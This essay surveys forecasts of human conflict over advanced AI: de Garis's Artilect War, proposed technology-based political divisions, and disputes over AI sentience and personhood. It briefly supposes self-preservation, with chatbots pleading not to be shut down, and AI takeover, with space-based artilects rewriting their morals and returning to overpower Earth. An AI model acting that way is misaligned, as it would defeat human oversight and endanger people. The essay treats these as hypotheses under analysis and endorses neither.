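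Brain implants might spread much less evenly, because people could use them to design better ones. The LessWrong post *How Humans Will Achieve Immortality by Transcending Biology* describes a scenario in which everyone at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, receives an implant that makes them cleverer. They then design a better implant, which makes them cleverer still, and so on. The post presents this as an alternative to the fear that AI will replace people. But if the process started inside one company, the gap in intelligence between its staff and everyone else would steadily widen, which is what de Garis worries about.

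However, uneven adoption of electricity did not set farmers against cities. Farmers wanted it too, and in the 1930s the US government began lending money to bring it to them. So merger may not require equal rates. It may be enough that the people who are behind want what the others have and expect they or their children will get it.

In a 2007 interview with Norm Nason, also titled *Hugo de Garis*, de Garis expects Terrans to be horrified that their children could become cyborgs and therefore "totally alien" to them. Parents who feel this way may fear a cheap implant more than an expensive one, because more of their neighbours' children will have it.

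This kind of horror can fade. Many people objected to test-tube babies before the first birth in 1978, but in vitro fertilisation is now routine in much of the world. However, it gave the children born through it no advantage over others, whereas a brain implant might. If it did, parents who refused implants would see their children fall behind, which could weaken their opposition or make them much angrier.

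The biggest problem with merger is probably timing. *AI Futurist Runs Amok*, Diplomatic Courier's review of one of Kurzweil's books, criticizes him for citing Neuralink as evidence of progress and then jumping to tiny robots in the brain, leaving out everything between. Any conflict would happen in that missing period, while implants were still risky and few people had them. Today's brain implants mostly restore lost abilities, such as hearing or controlling a computer. Kurzweil expects general AI by 2029. If he is right about the date, the first such systems will almost certainly run in data centres rather than in anyone's head, and opponents will easily distinguish the machines from themselves.

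### Opponents too weak to fight

If a large group of people refuse merger and are left out, they might still not fight a great war, because they would lose almost immediately. At Omdurman in 1898, for example, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese fighters in a few hours and lost about 50 soldiers. A similar gap between enhanced and unenhanced people would make a long war between equal camps very unlikely.

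Kurzweil supplies the premises for this argument. He expects machine intelligence to redesign itself faster and faster, until unenhanced people can no longer keep up. In *Robot wars*, Ball (2005) interviewed him after his keynote address on future warfare at a US Army science conference. Kurzweil predicted that within 25 years machines would match people where people were still better, mainly at recognising patterns, and would combine this with their existing advantages, such as speed and easy sharing of knowledge. If so, every machine on one side could learn almost at once what any one of them had learned on the battlefield.

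De Garis himself writes that if the Terrans wait too long, the artilects and Cyborgs will "easily defeat the humans". But he sees this as a reason to expect war, because Terrans who foresee defeat will attack while they still have a chance. The argument that weakness will prevent a war therefore holds only if the opponents fail to act before they become weak.

Before superhuman machines exist, there is no reason to expect their opponents to be weak. Opponents would have the same weapons as everyone else and might well have more people. They might also control governments, as the Terrans do in both versions of de Garis's war. Opposing superhuman machines does not require giving up all machines. A Terran government could use drones, surveillance, nuclear weapons and capable AI against people trying to build more advanced AI, much as Butler's anti-machinists used new weapons to abolish machinery.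 The argument that opponents would be weak is much more convincing when applied to people who refuse modern technology altogether.

In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil said that decisions in Washington and other capitals have "no impact" on the basic trends in technology. As evidence, he cited the two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression, which he believes did not disturb technology's smooth progress.

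This is weak evidence about what would happen if the major powers agreed to close chip factories. None of those events was an attempt to stop computing, and the governments fighting the wars were paying for more of it. A smooth worldwide trend also doesn't show which countries, or which side in a conflict, would own the machines.

Even if Kurzweil is right that opponents could never stop the technology, they might still go to war over it. By his own account, the First World War made no difference to technological progress, yet it killed millions. Some groups fight because they overestimate their chances, or because surrender seems worse than losing. The Sudanese army at Omdurman, for example, attacked across open ground. A lopsided war could also be a large one, since a much stronger side could kill enormous numbers of people with little risk to itself.

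The argument from weakness is most convincing if governments and their armed forces adopt advanced machines early and come to depend on them. Opponents would then have to fight the state from outside. There could be riots, sabotage and failed uprisings, but it is hard to see how the Terrans could raise an army.

### Builders who leave Earth

In his 1989 essay, de Garis suggested separating the camps as a possible way out of the dilemma. He wrote that space technology might allow whole populations of Cosmist scientists and technicians to move to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and "suffer the consequences".

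The builders in the 1989 forecast leave with the agreement of the people who fear them, or at least without having to hide, whereas in his 2001 draft they leave secretly for an asteroid colony and the crisis starts when they are discovered.

In his August 1997 mailing-list post, Finney wrote that Moravec expected the AIs in space to leave Earth alone for some time while their abilities developed, which would produce "temporary stability". Finney contrasted this with de Garis's more violent forecast, in which the Terrans pursue the builders into space to destroy them and the builders have to develop weapons as quickly as possible in response.

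According to Geraci, Moravec imagined that people would enjoy a "comfortable tribalism" rather like the Garden of Eden and later upload their minds into machines. Moravec also expected antisocial software to sell so badly that companies would stop making it. This argument is reasonable for household robots, whose owners can return them, but it offers little reassurance about machines in space with no customers on Earth.

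As early as his 1989 essay, de Garis objected that the artilects could come back and, with their superior intelligence, easily overcome any defences the Terrans had built. The emigrants might sincerely promise that this would never happen, but they could not promise it for machines that rewrite their own moral circuits. Distance might make an attack on Earth less likely and give people more warning, but it would not satisfy the Terrans in de Garis's 2001 draft, who insist on zero risk.

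The word "temporary" is also a problem for Moravec. If the machines will leave Earth alone only until they are strong, the best time for the Terrans to attack is before then. The stability would last only if the Terrans did not expect it to end, or if they could not reach the colony. Distance would help, since an attack across the solar system would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. Some Terrans might also accept a small risk that the machines return rather than fight a war that could kill billions, although de Garis says little about such people.

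Emigration is probably the least useful of these ideas for the next few decades. Developers need advanced chips and enormous amounts of electricity, and the industries that supply them are on Earth. A colony would need its own versions of those industries to build superhuman AI without help from Earth. By the time anyone could set them up, people on Earth would probably have had many years to build superhuman AI themselves.

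### What would count as evidence

De Garis expected the Artilect War in the second half of the century, so the fact that it has not happened does not yet favour the peaceful forecasts. Some earlier signs would help to distinguish his forecast from the peaceful ones.

| Possible way out | Signs that it is working | Signs that de Garis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Healthy people adopt implants that improve their thinking, and opposition falls as more people have them | A large group keeps refusing, and starts to treat people with implants as enemies |
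| Weak opponents | Armies and police come to depend on advanced AI before opponents gain power | Opponents win control of governments first, and use force against builders |
| Emigration | Builders move away, and the people who opposed them lose interest | Opponents demand a ban everywhere, and threaten places that accept the builders |

Ordinary use of AI would be poor evidence of merger. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still want governments to stop companies building anything cleverer, because the chatbot remains a separate machine. Better evidence would come from people who have changed their own abilities, and from whether their relatives and neighbours still trust them.

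Companies can already move between towns and countries, so some effects of separation can be seen before there are space colonies. A resident who opposes a data centre because it would raise her electricity bill may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere, but the move does not help someone who fears human extinction. Separation could therefore calm a movement made up mostly of people with local complaints, though it would do very little for the people de Garis calls Terrans.

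## Forecasts that technology would replace left and right as the main political division

People could also fight over superhuman machines in elections and courts, as they do in most disputes over technology. Since the 1970s, several writers have predicted that disagreement over how far to remake humanity would come to rival or replace the division between left and right. Most were thinking more about genetics, life extension and space travel than about AI, and few expected a war. But they were more specific than de Garis about who would ally with whom.

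### Up-wingers

In *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* (1973), F.M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, put the political left and right together on one side. He accused the "Right-Left establishment" of being "resigned to humanity's basic predicament" and trying only to make life better within it (reprinted in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*). Up-wingers accept no part of that predicament as permanent.

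FM-2030 expected the old left and right to end up on the same side, defending human limits against people who wanted to abolish them. A conservative and a socialist may argue about who should pay for a hospital, but both assume that every patient will eventually die. He thought this shared assumption mattered more than the argument.

He was recruiting for a movement as well as predicting one, and he got the timing wrong. In a 1981 magazine article, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, he expected the world to be in "a new orbit in history" around 2010, but that year American and European politicians were mostly arguing about debt, banks and health insurance.

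### Hughes's third axis

James Hughes, an American sociologist and transhumanist, developed the idea more carefully in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Transhumanists want people to use technology to extend their abilities and their lives. Hughes started from two familiar political axes, which he also describes in *Technoprogressive Biopolitics of Human Enhancement* (2009). The economic axis covers taxes, trade unions and the welfare state. The cultural axis covers issues such as race, gender, sexuality and religion. One axis is not enough because someone's view of trade unions predicts their view of taxes fairly well, but their view of gay marriage less well.

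*Citizen Cyborg* added a biopolitical axis, with transhumanists at one end and people who want to protect human nature from technology, often called bioconservatives, at the other. Hughes expected this axis to be at least partly independent of the other two, so each of the four older political camps would split in two over technology, making eight.

The case of Terri Schiavo shows how the map works. Schiavo, a woman in Florida, suffered severe brain damage in 1990, and her doctors concluded that she would never regain consciousness. Her husband wanted to remove her feeding tube, her parents fought him in court for years, and in March 2005 Congress passed a law to get them another hearing. On the cultural axis, this should have been a contest between religious conservatives and secular liberals. But Ralph Nader, Jesse Jackson and the Democratic senator Tom Harkin also wanted to keep her alive,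 as did many disability-rights activists, while libertarians broke with the Christian right. Hughes saw the new biopolitics at work. In simplified form, his map looks like this:

| Group | Economic axis | Cultural axis | Biopolitical axis | Feeding tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian right | Right | Conservative | Bioconservative | Keep |
| Disability-rights activists | Left | Progressive | Bioconservative | Keep |
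| Libertarians | Right | Progressive | Transhumanist | Husband decides |
| Secular progressives | Left | Progressive | Transhumanist | Husband decides |

Disability activists and the Christian right disagree on two of the three axes and agree on the third, the biopolitical axis. Hughes's transhumanists value a conscious mind, whatever kind of body it has, and they think Schiavo no longer had one. Bioconservatives think a living human being has the same rights whether or not she is conscious. The activists had their own reason to agree with the bioconservatives, because they feared that relatives and doctors would treat disabled lives as not worth living.

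The map explains who took which side, but groups can agree about a court case without joining the same party. Most disability activists still needed the public services that the economic left defended. A political division becomes the main one only when people will give up something they want on other issues for its sake. Hughes seems to have been willing to do this. He is a social democrat who wants everyone to have access to new treatments, but according to a review in Reason, if he had to choose, he would reluctantly take progress in biotechnology even if the rich got it first. Few other social democrats seem likely to make that choice.

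The New Atlantis objected that transhumanism was too academic and too far from everyday concerns to organise American politics. It gave the example of Zoltan Istvan, who ran for president as a transhumanist and drove around the country in a bus shaped like a coffin.

### Why Hughes withdrew his forecast

In *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All*, Hughes (2020) gave up the prediction that technology would replace left and right as the main political division. He still thought the three-dimensional map worked for intellectuals, but ordinary politics had not followed it. The 2008 recession made inequality a central issue again, and each new dispute over science then split along existing political lines. The left championed stem-cell research and action on climate change while the right opposed both, and by 2020 even wearing masks was a partisan issue. He concluded that the politics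 of technology had become part of the culture wars.

Hughes attributes this to education. Graduates are more likely to expect technology to benefit them and to trust scientists and regulators, and they were already moving towards the progressive side of the cultural axis. He cites a 2018 survey in which 38% of Americans with postgraduate education thought automation had helped workers in general, compared with 19% of those without a college degree. American election rules leave room for only two large parties, which makes it even harder for a new axis to produce a new party.

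This is good evidence about masks and climate science, but a voter can trust scientists without wanting to change humanity through technologies such as brain implants. She may even fear advanced AI because scientists have warned her about it. Hughes also reports a Pew Research Center finding that education and income predict enthusiasm for existing technologies, such as laser eye surgery, better than they predict enthusiasm for brain chips and genetic enhancement. His explanation is therefore weaker for the technologies his original map covered. However, he cites other surveys in which education strongly predicted support for gene therapies and brain implants, so the question was still open. He was writing two years before ChatGPT, when AI was a minor issue in most elections.

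### Fuller's quarter turn

The sociologist Steve Fuller made a bolder prediction in 2012, just after a French presidential election. Project Syndicate's *The Future of Ideological Conflict* traces left and right to the French National Assembly after 1789, where supporters of king and Church sat to the president's right and their opponents to his left. Fuller thought falling turnout in most democracies suggested that this division had become obsolete. France was a poor example, since about 80% of its voters had just turned out.

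Fuller (2012) expected the political spectrum to turn by 90 degrees, with "down and up" replacing left and right. Traditionalists from the right and communitarians from the left would unite around the precautionary principle, which requires people who want to do something risky to show that it is safe. Libertarians from the right and technocrats from the left would unite around the "proactionary" principle, which favours taking risks for the sake of progress and requires opponents to make the case for stopping. The first group would be attached to the earth, and the second would look to the sky. Fuller expected proactionaries to re-engineer human biology at the very least, and perhaps to replace it with something more intelligent and durable.

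Traditionalists and communitarians both value ties that people inherit or share, and a technology that changes what people are could dissolve those ties. They could work together just by voting against proposals. An alliance between libertarians and technocrats looks more difficult, because libertarians want the government to stay out of research and technocrats may want the government to run it. They would agree that the experiments should happen but argue about who pays when one goes wrong. If Fuller is right about the new poles, the precautionary side will probably organise first.

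Fuller admitted that both principles were still marginal in mainstream politics. In a later interview in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, he argued that up-wingers and down-wingers were beginning to form a new political axis.

Fuller and Hughes both expect libertarians and some of the left to favour the same technologies. Hughes originally forecast that the two groups would still oppose each other over taxes and would need a separate coalition for each kind of issue. Fuller expects them to belong to the same side in general, with their old quarrel over taxes becoming a minor one within it.

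### Altered and unaltered humans

The health lawyer George Annas and his co-authors wanted to settle these questions by law, but they also predicted what might happen if the law failed. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, proposed a treaty to outlaw human cloning and any deliberate genetic change that children would inherit. Much of their case is about the safety and welfare of the children, but they also argue that the technology could lead to genocide:

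1. Once people can clone a human being, they will try to produce "better" children by altering the genes as well.
2. If that fails, nothing more happens. If it works, a new species or subspecies of humans emerges.
3. The new humans will probably regard the old ones as inferior, and "fit for slavery or slaughter".
4. The old humans may see the new ones as a threat, and kill them first if they can.

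De Garis's Terrans also attack while they can still win, but their targets are adults who have chosen to build something dangerous. The unaltered humans in the 2002 article would attack people who had no choice about how they were born, and who had parents, friends and probably voters on their side. Altered people also couldn't give up their genes the way a Cosmist could give up Cosmism. If each group believed the other was dangerous by nature, it would be harder to offer terms that either could accept.

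The two forecasts also differ on what a ban would do. In their 2002 article, Annas and colleagues argue that a treaty would prevent the killing by ensuring that only one kind of human ever exists. In de Garis's 2001 draft, a ban on artilects drives the builders into hiding and leads to the war. The disagreement is about enforcement. Annas and colleagues recognise that laboratories can move from country to country, and say that monitoring and enforcement may be the hardest part of the treaty, but they leave the details for later. De Garis imagines those details at length and finds them frightening.

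The third step is the weakest. Annas had argued earlier, in *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths*, that people have often justified killing by labelling their enemies subhuman, citing the Crusades as an example. But crusaders and their victims belonged to the same species. The example shows that people can commit massacres without a biological difference, so preventing such a difference would not remove the danger. It also doesn't show that a real difference would make massacres likely.

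In IEET's *Humanism for personhood*, Hughes accused Annas and Andrews of "human-racism" because they tied human rights to membership of the human species. The objection is serious because people would lose their rights as soon as others classified them as a new species, which would make a first strike easier to justify. The draft treaty does address the risk that altered people would lose their rights, but it does so by preventing anyone from creating them.

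One very small test came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. A court sent him to prison, but nobody treated the girls as an enemy species. The edit was meant to make them resistant to HIV, though, and people might react differently to children who were clearly more intelligent than their classmates.

### Faggella's nine positions

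Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, applied this kind of map to AI. In Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he explains his Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, which sorts views by what future people want and how they want to get there. The columns are three futures. Preservation means nobody should build anything significantly beyond humans, whether a strong AI or an enhanced brain. Progression allows both, with humanity still at the centre and AI mostly as its tool. Ascension means hoping that intelligence will eventually rise far beyond humanity. The rows are three methods: strict national and international control, collaboration through treaties and bodies like the United Nations, and open development with no regulation.

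| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Controlled | Roman Yampolskiy, near the border with A2 | | |
| B. Collaborative | | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Faggella |
| C. Open | | | William Gibson's cyberpunk fiction |

Faggella placed himself and the two AI researchers, and John Koetsier suggested Gibson. Faggella hopes for ascension but would stay around B2 for a while, because he doesn't think the first powerful AI would automatically be a good successor to humanity.

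De Garis's Terrans belong in the preservation column and his Cosmists in the ascension column. The main addition is the progression column, which includes people who want very capable machines that remain tools, an option de Garis considered naive. The matrix also separates goals from methods. Someone who wants AI to surpass humanity and someone who dreads it can agree that governments should control development tightly for the next ten years.

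How much the matrix helps depends on where people stand. Its nine positions make 36 pairs, and in 18 of them the two sides share either a goal or a method. But people may not be spread evenly across the positions. Faggella noticed that supporters of preservation tend to favour control, because it is hard to stop a technology without it. If nearly everyone who wants ascension also wants open development, most people will be near A1 or C3, and the matrix will describe the same two hostile camps that he hoped to get away from.

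He designed it as a "tool for discourse" and told Koetsier that nobody should treat a position as a permanent label, but he expects a serious conflict. The podcast London Futurists describes his idea of a "Political Singularity", the moment when the general public realises that the most important question is whether humanity should create AI with godlike powers, and under what conditions. In Emerj's *The International Governance of AI*, subtitled "We Unite or We Fight", he predicts that struggles over AI in 15 to 40 years will concern the future course of intelligence as well as economic and military power.

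Faggella's experience suggests that this moment may not come soon. He has interviewed nearly a thousand people who lead AI work, many of them in large companies, and found that most do not want to discuss a future beyond humanity and would rather believe that their children will still be using the family lake house in 20 years.

### Joe Allen and the return of the Artilect War

Recent writers with quite different politics have also described a division between humans and machines. The blog essay *Between Black Sky and Green Earth* describes a "Vertical Axis" on which a socialist might be a transhumanist or want to return to nature, and a conservative might be a techno-optimist or a traditional farmer. These groupings resemble Fuller's alliances, but the essay lists superhuman AI as its first question. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from a US Marine Corps university, predicts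 that AI will surpass human ability within about a decade and describes three competing "AI tribes". It warns of a "phantasmal war" that would destroy the cohesion of societies, a more diffuse conflict than a fight between two armies.

Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, revived de Garis's forecast in *Countdown to Gigadeath*. He retells the story of Cosmists and Terrans and calls de Garis's vision the most gruesome and the most honest of the transhumanist futures. Allen sometimes feels that people are heading for a "computerized race war" between cyborgs and "legacy humans". This division is closer to Annas's than to de Garis's, because the two camps differ physically as well as in their beliefs.

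Allen describes the builders in religious terms, as people who think the universe has no god and that they must make one. He is also a populist, so he stresses that only a handful of technologists, companies and generals will decide, and that everyone else must worship the result or go "into the abyss". The war de Garis forecast in 2008 needs huge numbers of people on both sides, but a populist version needs only a small elite and a public that resents it. Bannon makes a similar division in an interview that Noema's *A New Political Compass* quotes. He attacks "techno-feudalists" who, he says, care nothing for human beings, but he also calls them "super-progressive liberals", so he still identifies the enemy in terms of left and right even while he appeals to humans against machines.

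Allen is less confident than his title may suggest. He calls himself an agnostic about superhuman AI, expects the technology to disappoint as most technologies do, and thinks a nuclear war between existing powers is about as likely as the Artilect War. He takes the Artilect War seriously mainly because rivalry between the United States and China could push military technology towards it, whether or not many people become Cosmists. He also suspects that de Garis, who worked at two Chinese universities from 2006 to 2010, influenced Chinese technologists, but he admits that nobody knows how much technology was transferred.

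### Where the social groups would come from

A cleavage needs a social group, an identity and organisations. Of the three, these writers explain identity best. People can use the labels "up-winger", "transhumanist" and "legacy human" to say who they are and whom they oppose, though Faggella deliberately avoids this.

These forecasts mostly assume the social groups that a new political division would need. Fuller rearranges four schools of thought, but he would also need to show that each has a base in some occupation, class or region whose members would realign with it. FM-2030 appeals to a temperament rather than a social group. Annas and colleagues describe the clearest groups, since people would be born into them, but one of the two does not exist. Allen's "ordinary people" include nearly everybody, and members of a group that large have many other loyalties.

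Hughes abandoned his forecast because he eventually identified a real social group, people with degrees. Graduates already had a side in the culture wars, so he thought technology would strengthen an existing division instead of creating one. Reviving the forecast for AI requires finding people whom AI affects in the same way and who are not already firmly attached to a party. Workers who lose their jobs to AI might become such a group, particularly if graduates and manual workers lose them at the same time.

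The forecasts also contain little about political organisation, apart from Hughes's point about American election rules. Istvan had a party name and a campaign bus, but few voters thought of themselves as transhumanists.

### The alliances in checkable form

A survey measuring a large sample of voters' views on superhuman AI, economics and culture could help test some of these forecasts. If Hughes was right in 2004, views on AI should be nearly uncorrelated with the other two. If he was right in 2020, they should correlate strongly with cultural views and education. If Fuller is right, views on AI should predict how people vote better than views on taxes do.

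| Forecast | Who should be allied | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| FM-2030 (1973) | The established left and right, against up-wingers | One established party adopts the up-wing programme and the other fights it |
| Hughes (2004) | Religious conservatives with left-wing critics of technology; libertarian with social-democratic transhumanists | Views on technology line up with economic or cultural views |
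| Hughes (2020) | Graduates and cultural progressives for new technology; less educated cultural conservatives against | Opposition is as strong among progressive graduates |
| Fuller (2012) | Traditionalists with communitarians; libertarians with technocrats | These groups co-operate on AI but keep voting for their old parties |
| Faggella | People with different goals who accept the same controls, at least for now | Goals and methods line up, so that only two camps remain |
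| Allen | Ordinary people of all parties, against a small technological elite | Large numbers of ordinary people side with the builders |

Joint statements would be weak evidence for any of these alliances, because a bishop and a trade union leader can sign the same letter about AI without giving anything up. Stronger evidence would be a religious conservative voting for a pro-choice candidate because of her position on AI, or a libertarian donor funding a candidate who wants to raise taxes.

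## Forecasts of conflict over the moral standing of AI systems

De Garis and Faggella expected people to fight over what to build. Several academics and at least one senior technology executive expect a fight over whether existing AI systems have moral standing, meaning that people owe them consideration for their own sake. This dispute could start without superhuman machines, for example over a chatbot that a widower talks to every evening.

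Consciousness means having any experience at all, while sentience usually means being able to feel things such as pain or pleasure. Many philosophers think sentience is necessary for moral standing. Legal personhood means only that the law lets something hold rights and duties of its own. A company is a legal person although it feels nothing, while a dog is not one, even though it feels pain and the law protects it from cruelty.

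### How the disagreement would begin

In *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict?* (2024), Lucius Caviola, a social scientist now at Cambridge, gave one of the fullest accounts of how this might happen. He expected people to spend much of their time with AI tutors, therapists, friends and romantic partners. Many would grow attached to them, and some would conclude that their companions had feelings, while other people would regard the same companions as just software. Customers might also want companions with realistic human desires, including a desire for freedom, and companies would probably supply them.

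Nobody has a test that could settle the argument. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explained why to Strickland in *Worry About Sentient AI*. If a mouse behaves as though it is in pain, the best explanation is that it is in pain, because a mouse doesn't know what people find persuasive. But a large language model has learned from human writing how to describe pain convincingly, so its words would be much the same whether or not it felt anything. Birch calls this the gaming problem.

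The alternative is to look inside the system. Birch and 18 other researchers tried this in 2022 and 2023, using theories of human consciousness. According to one of these, global workspace theory, information from different parts of the brain competes to enter a shared workspace, and the brain then broadcasts the winning information to the systems that plan and act. Researchers can check whether an AI system has a similar structure, and the group concluded that existing systems did not. But the result will persuade only people who accept the theory, and by one recent count there are 22 theories of consciousness.

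The disagreement could turn bitter because each side thinks the other is risking something terrible. If AI systems can suffer, Caviola argues, companies might create billions of them and cause more suffering than humans have caused in all of history. If they can't, protecting them wastes money that could help people or animals. Giving a dangerous system more autonomy could also be catastrophic, whether or not it has feelings. The two sides therefore disagree about which option is cautious, so a person who is unsure can't simply choose that one.

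### Birch and Suleyman

Birch predicted "huge social ruptures" over AI sentience in a 2024 interview with the Guardian, which Undark (2025) later quoted. He expected believers in AI sentience to accuse their opponents of cruelly exploiting AI, and the opponents to call the believers deluded. He repeated the forecast to Strickland, though he does not think current language models are good candidates for sentience. He worries that people will wrongly attribute feelings to chatbots, and that they will keep treating AI systems as "tools and playthings" long after some of them have become sentient. In his view, the worst case is a divided society in which the believers are right, because everyone else would be inflicting terrible harm without knowing it.

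Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind, reached a similar forecast from a different worry. Suleyman (2025), in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, describes what he calls seemingly conscious AI, a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness but is blank inside. He lists what it would need:

- fluent language and an empathetic personality;
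- a long memory, from which it could build consistent claims about its own experiences and a sense of self;
- apparent desires of its own, such as curiosity;
- the ability to set goals, make plans and act on them with little supervision.

Suleyman thought developers could combine these within two or three years, mostly with existing technology. Some users would then campaign for the systems' rights, and nobody could straightforwardly refute them. He wrote that this would add "a chaotic new axis of division" to a world already arguing about identity and rights. In a shorter newspaper version, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), he expected some people to demand citizenship for AI.

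Birch and Suleyman disagree about what to do. Birch wants regulation before sentient AI arrives, perhaps modelled on the rules for animal experiments, which require researchers to get a licence and tell a regulator what harms and benefits they expect. Suleyman wants companies to prevent the illusion of consciousness by never claiming or hinting that their systems are conscious, and by designing in moments that remind users they are talking to a machine, perhaps as a legal requirement. He calls research on the welfare of AI models "both premature, and frankly dangerous", because he thinks it will feed delusions and distract from the welfare of people and animals.

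Suleyman's plan might well prevent some of the conflict, since people are less likely to campaign for a system that keeps reminding them it is software. But he writes that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will be able to build a seemingly conscious AI, so restraint by large companies would not be enough. He also admits that memory and autonomy are much of what makes AI useful, and companies will be reluctant to give them up.

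The gaming problem is a more serious difficulty for Suleyman's plan. A model's trained denial that it has feelings is as poor a guide to whether it has them as its claim to have them. If a future system could suffer, his design rules would hide the suffering. Suleyman would reply that there is no evidence that any current system suffers, and Birch mostly agrees. They disagree mainly about how much to prepare for a possibility that nobody can yet test.

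If a government licenses research because it might create sentient AI, as Birch proposes, many people will take that as official confirmation that AI might be sentient, and some will start to wonder whether the AI companion on their phone is. Suleyman would be quick to raise this drawback. The two plans are partly compatible, though, because a company could stop its chatbots from pleading not to be shut down and also let a regulator inspect its riskier experiments.

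### What people believe, and what they would grant

These forecasts depend on a substantial number of people believing that AI systems have feelings, or at least supporting their protection. Believing that something has feelings doesn't always lead people to support protecting it, as most people's treatment of animals shows. For example, someone can believe that pigs feel pain and still eat them.

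The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has asked a representative sample of US adults about AI sentience and legal rights for AI in its AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which began in 2021. In the 2023 results that Caviola cites, only a small minority thought any existing AI was sentient, yet 38% favoured giving AI systems legal rights and more than half opposed it. Many of the supporters must therefore have been thinking of future systems, or had reasons that did not depend on sentience. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the institute's paper on the survey, reports that among people who thought sentient AI would ever arrive, the median guess was that it would take five years.

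Support for AI rights may also depend on which rights are proposed. Caviola mentions another survey in which people were more willing to grant robots basic rights, such as access to energy, than civil rights, such as voting or owning property. A campaign to stop users from tormenting chatbots would probably find more support than one to let chatbots vote.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
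|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | Representative US sample | Whether AI could ever be sentient | 38% yes, 24% no, the rest unsure |
| AIMS, 2023 | Representative US sample | Whether AI systems should have legal rights | 38% for, more than half against |
| Caviola's research on public attitudes | Ordinary people | Whether AI consciousness is possible in principle | About 23% yes |
| Caviola and Saad, 2025 | 67 experts | Chance of a conscious AI with at least a human capacity for welfare by 2050 | Median of 50% |

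Caviola gave the 23% figure in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM interview. It is lower than the 38% of AIMS survey respondents who said AI could one day be sentient, but the questions and samples differed, so the gap does not show that belief is falling.

Other experiments suggest that better technology may not change many minds. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments with a total of 3,455 participants. The researchers asked them to imagine future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and abilities. On average, participants still attributed very little consciousness to these systems.

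This is evidence against the forecasts of Birch and Suleyman, who both expect human-like behaviour to convince people, but it isn't decisive. Imagining a lifelike machine for a few minutes is very different from living with one for years, and in these forecasts, belief comes mainly from attachment. An average can also hide a minority with strong views. Still, the evidence so far suggests a small group of believers and a large sceptical majority, rather than two camps of similar size.

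Experts take the possibility much more seriously. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, including philosophers of mind, AI researchers and professional-standard forecasters. The median expert put the chance that conscious AI is possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that someone will eventually create it at 73%. The public's 23% is a share of people rather than a probability, so it is not directly comparable with these numbers. The experts' estimates may also be high because people who already thought conscious AI likely chose to study it. Caviola told PRISM that his team got similar answers in a separate survey of AI researchers found through their publications, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely.

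The same experts expected conscious AI to multiply quickly. Their median estimate was that within ten years of the first conscious system, all such systems together would have as much capacity for welfare as all humans. If so, society would have about a decade to reach some agreement on a question philosophers have debated for centuries.

Even if a scientific breakthrough led people to agree about AI consciousness, they could still argue about how much to give up to protect AI systems. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI specialists and members of the US public to assume that an AI had subjective experience, and to say what protection it should receive. Respondents in both groups disagreed widely.

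*What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) uses attitudes to animals as a guide and stresses that economic and social pressures shape what people believe about other minds. The comparison suggests a less dramatic outcome than a rupture, in which people might treat their AI companions like pets and ignore millions of systems working out of sight, much as pet owners ignore factory farms. Caviola took this possibility seriously in his 2024 post, noting that the animal rights movement is still comparatively small. He also thought AI might attract stronger support than animals do, because an AI companion can hold a conversation and ask for help.

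### Bills, campaigns and a retired chatbot

American state legislators have started writing laws against AI personhood, although hardly anyone is campaigning for it. Cody Maynard, a Republican in the Oklahoma House, proposed a ban in January 2026. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he argued that an AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He had heard about people trying to marry AI companions, but much of his concern was that companies would blame their software for accidents, such as a self-driving car crash.

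A Missouri bill by Republican state senator Mike Moon goes further. It would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from owning property, marrying a person or running a company. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) covered a Senate committee hearing on the bill in March, when a similar House bill had not yet reached the floor. Moon had tried Pi, a chatbot from Suleyman's previous company, and complained that it never told him he was wrong. A legislature can decide how courts treat AI, but its declaration doesn't affect whether a system is sentient, so the law would be factually wrong if scientists later found that some systems were.

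Democrats have proposed similar rules. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). She wanted to stop criminals from using AI to escape responsibility (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

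Public Radio Tulsa lists Idaho, Utah, Washington and South Carolina among the states where legislators have proposed or passed measures denying personhood to AI. Idaho's 2022 law and Utah's 2024 law also deny personhood to animals and inanimate objects, so neither was mainly a response to chatbots.

The sponsors in these states come from both parties and want much the same thing, although in 2024 Caviola wondered whether Democrats would come to support AI rights and Republicans to oppose them. In Missouri the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because unclear definitions might invite lawsuits and discourage investment, not because it thought AI deserved rights. These bills are therefore better evidence of a dispute about legal liability than of the rupture Birch predicted.

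Campaigns for AI rights have been small. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and Google fired him. A group called People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners, named after AI systems that learn from rewards, also attracted little support. Caviola thought both efforts were probably too early rather than hopeless, which may be right, though any failed movement could easily be explained this way.

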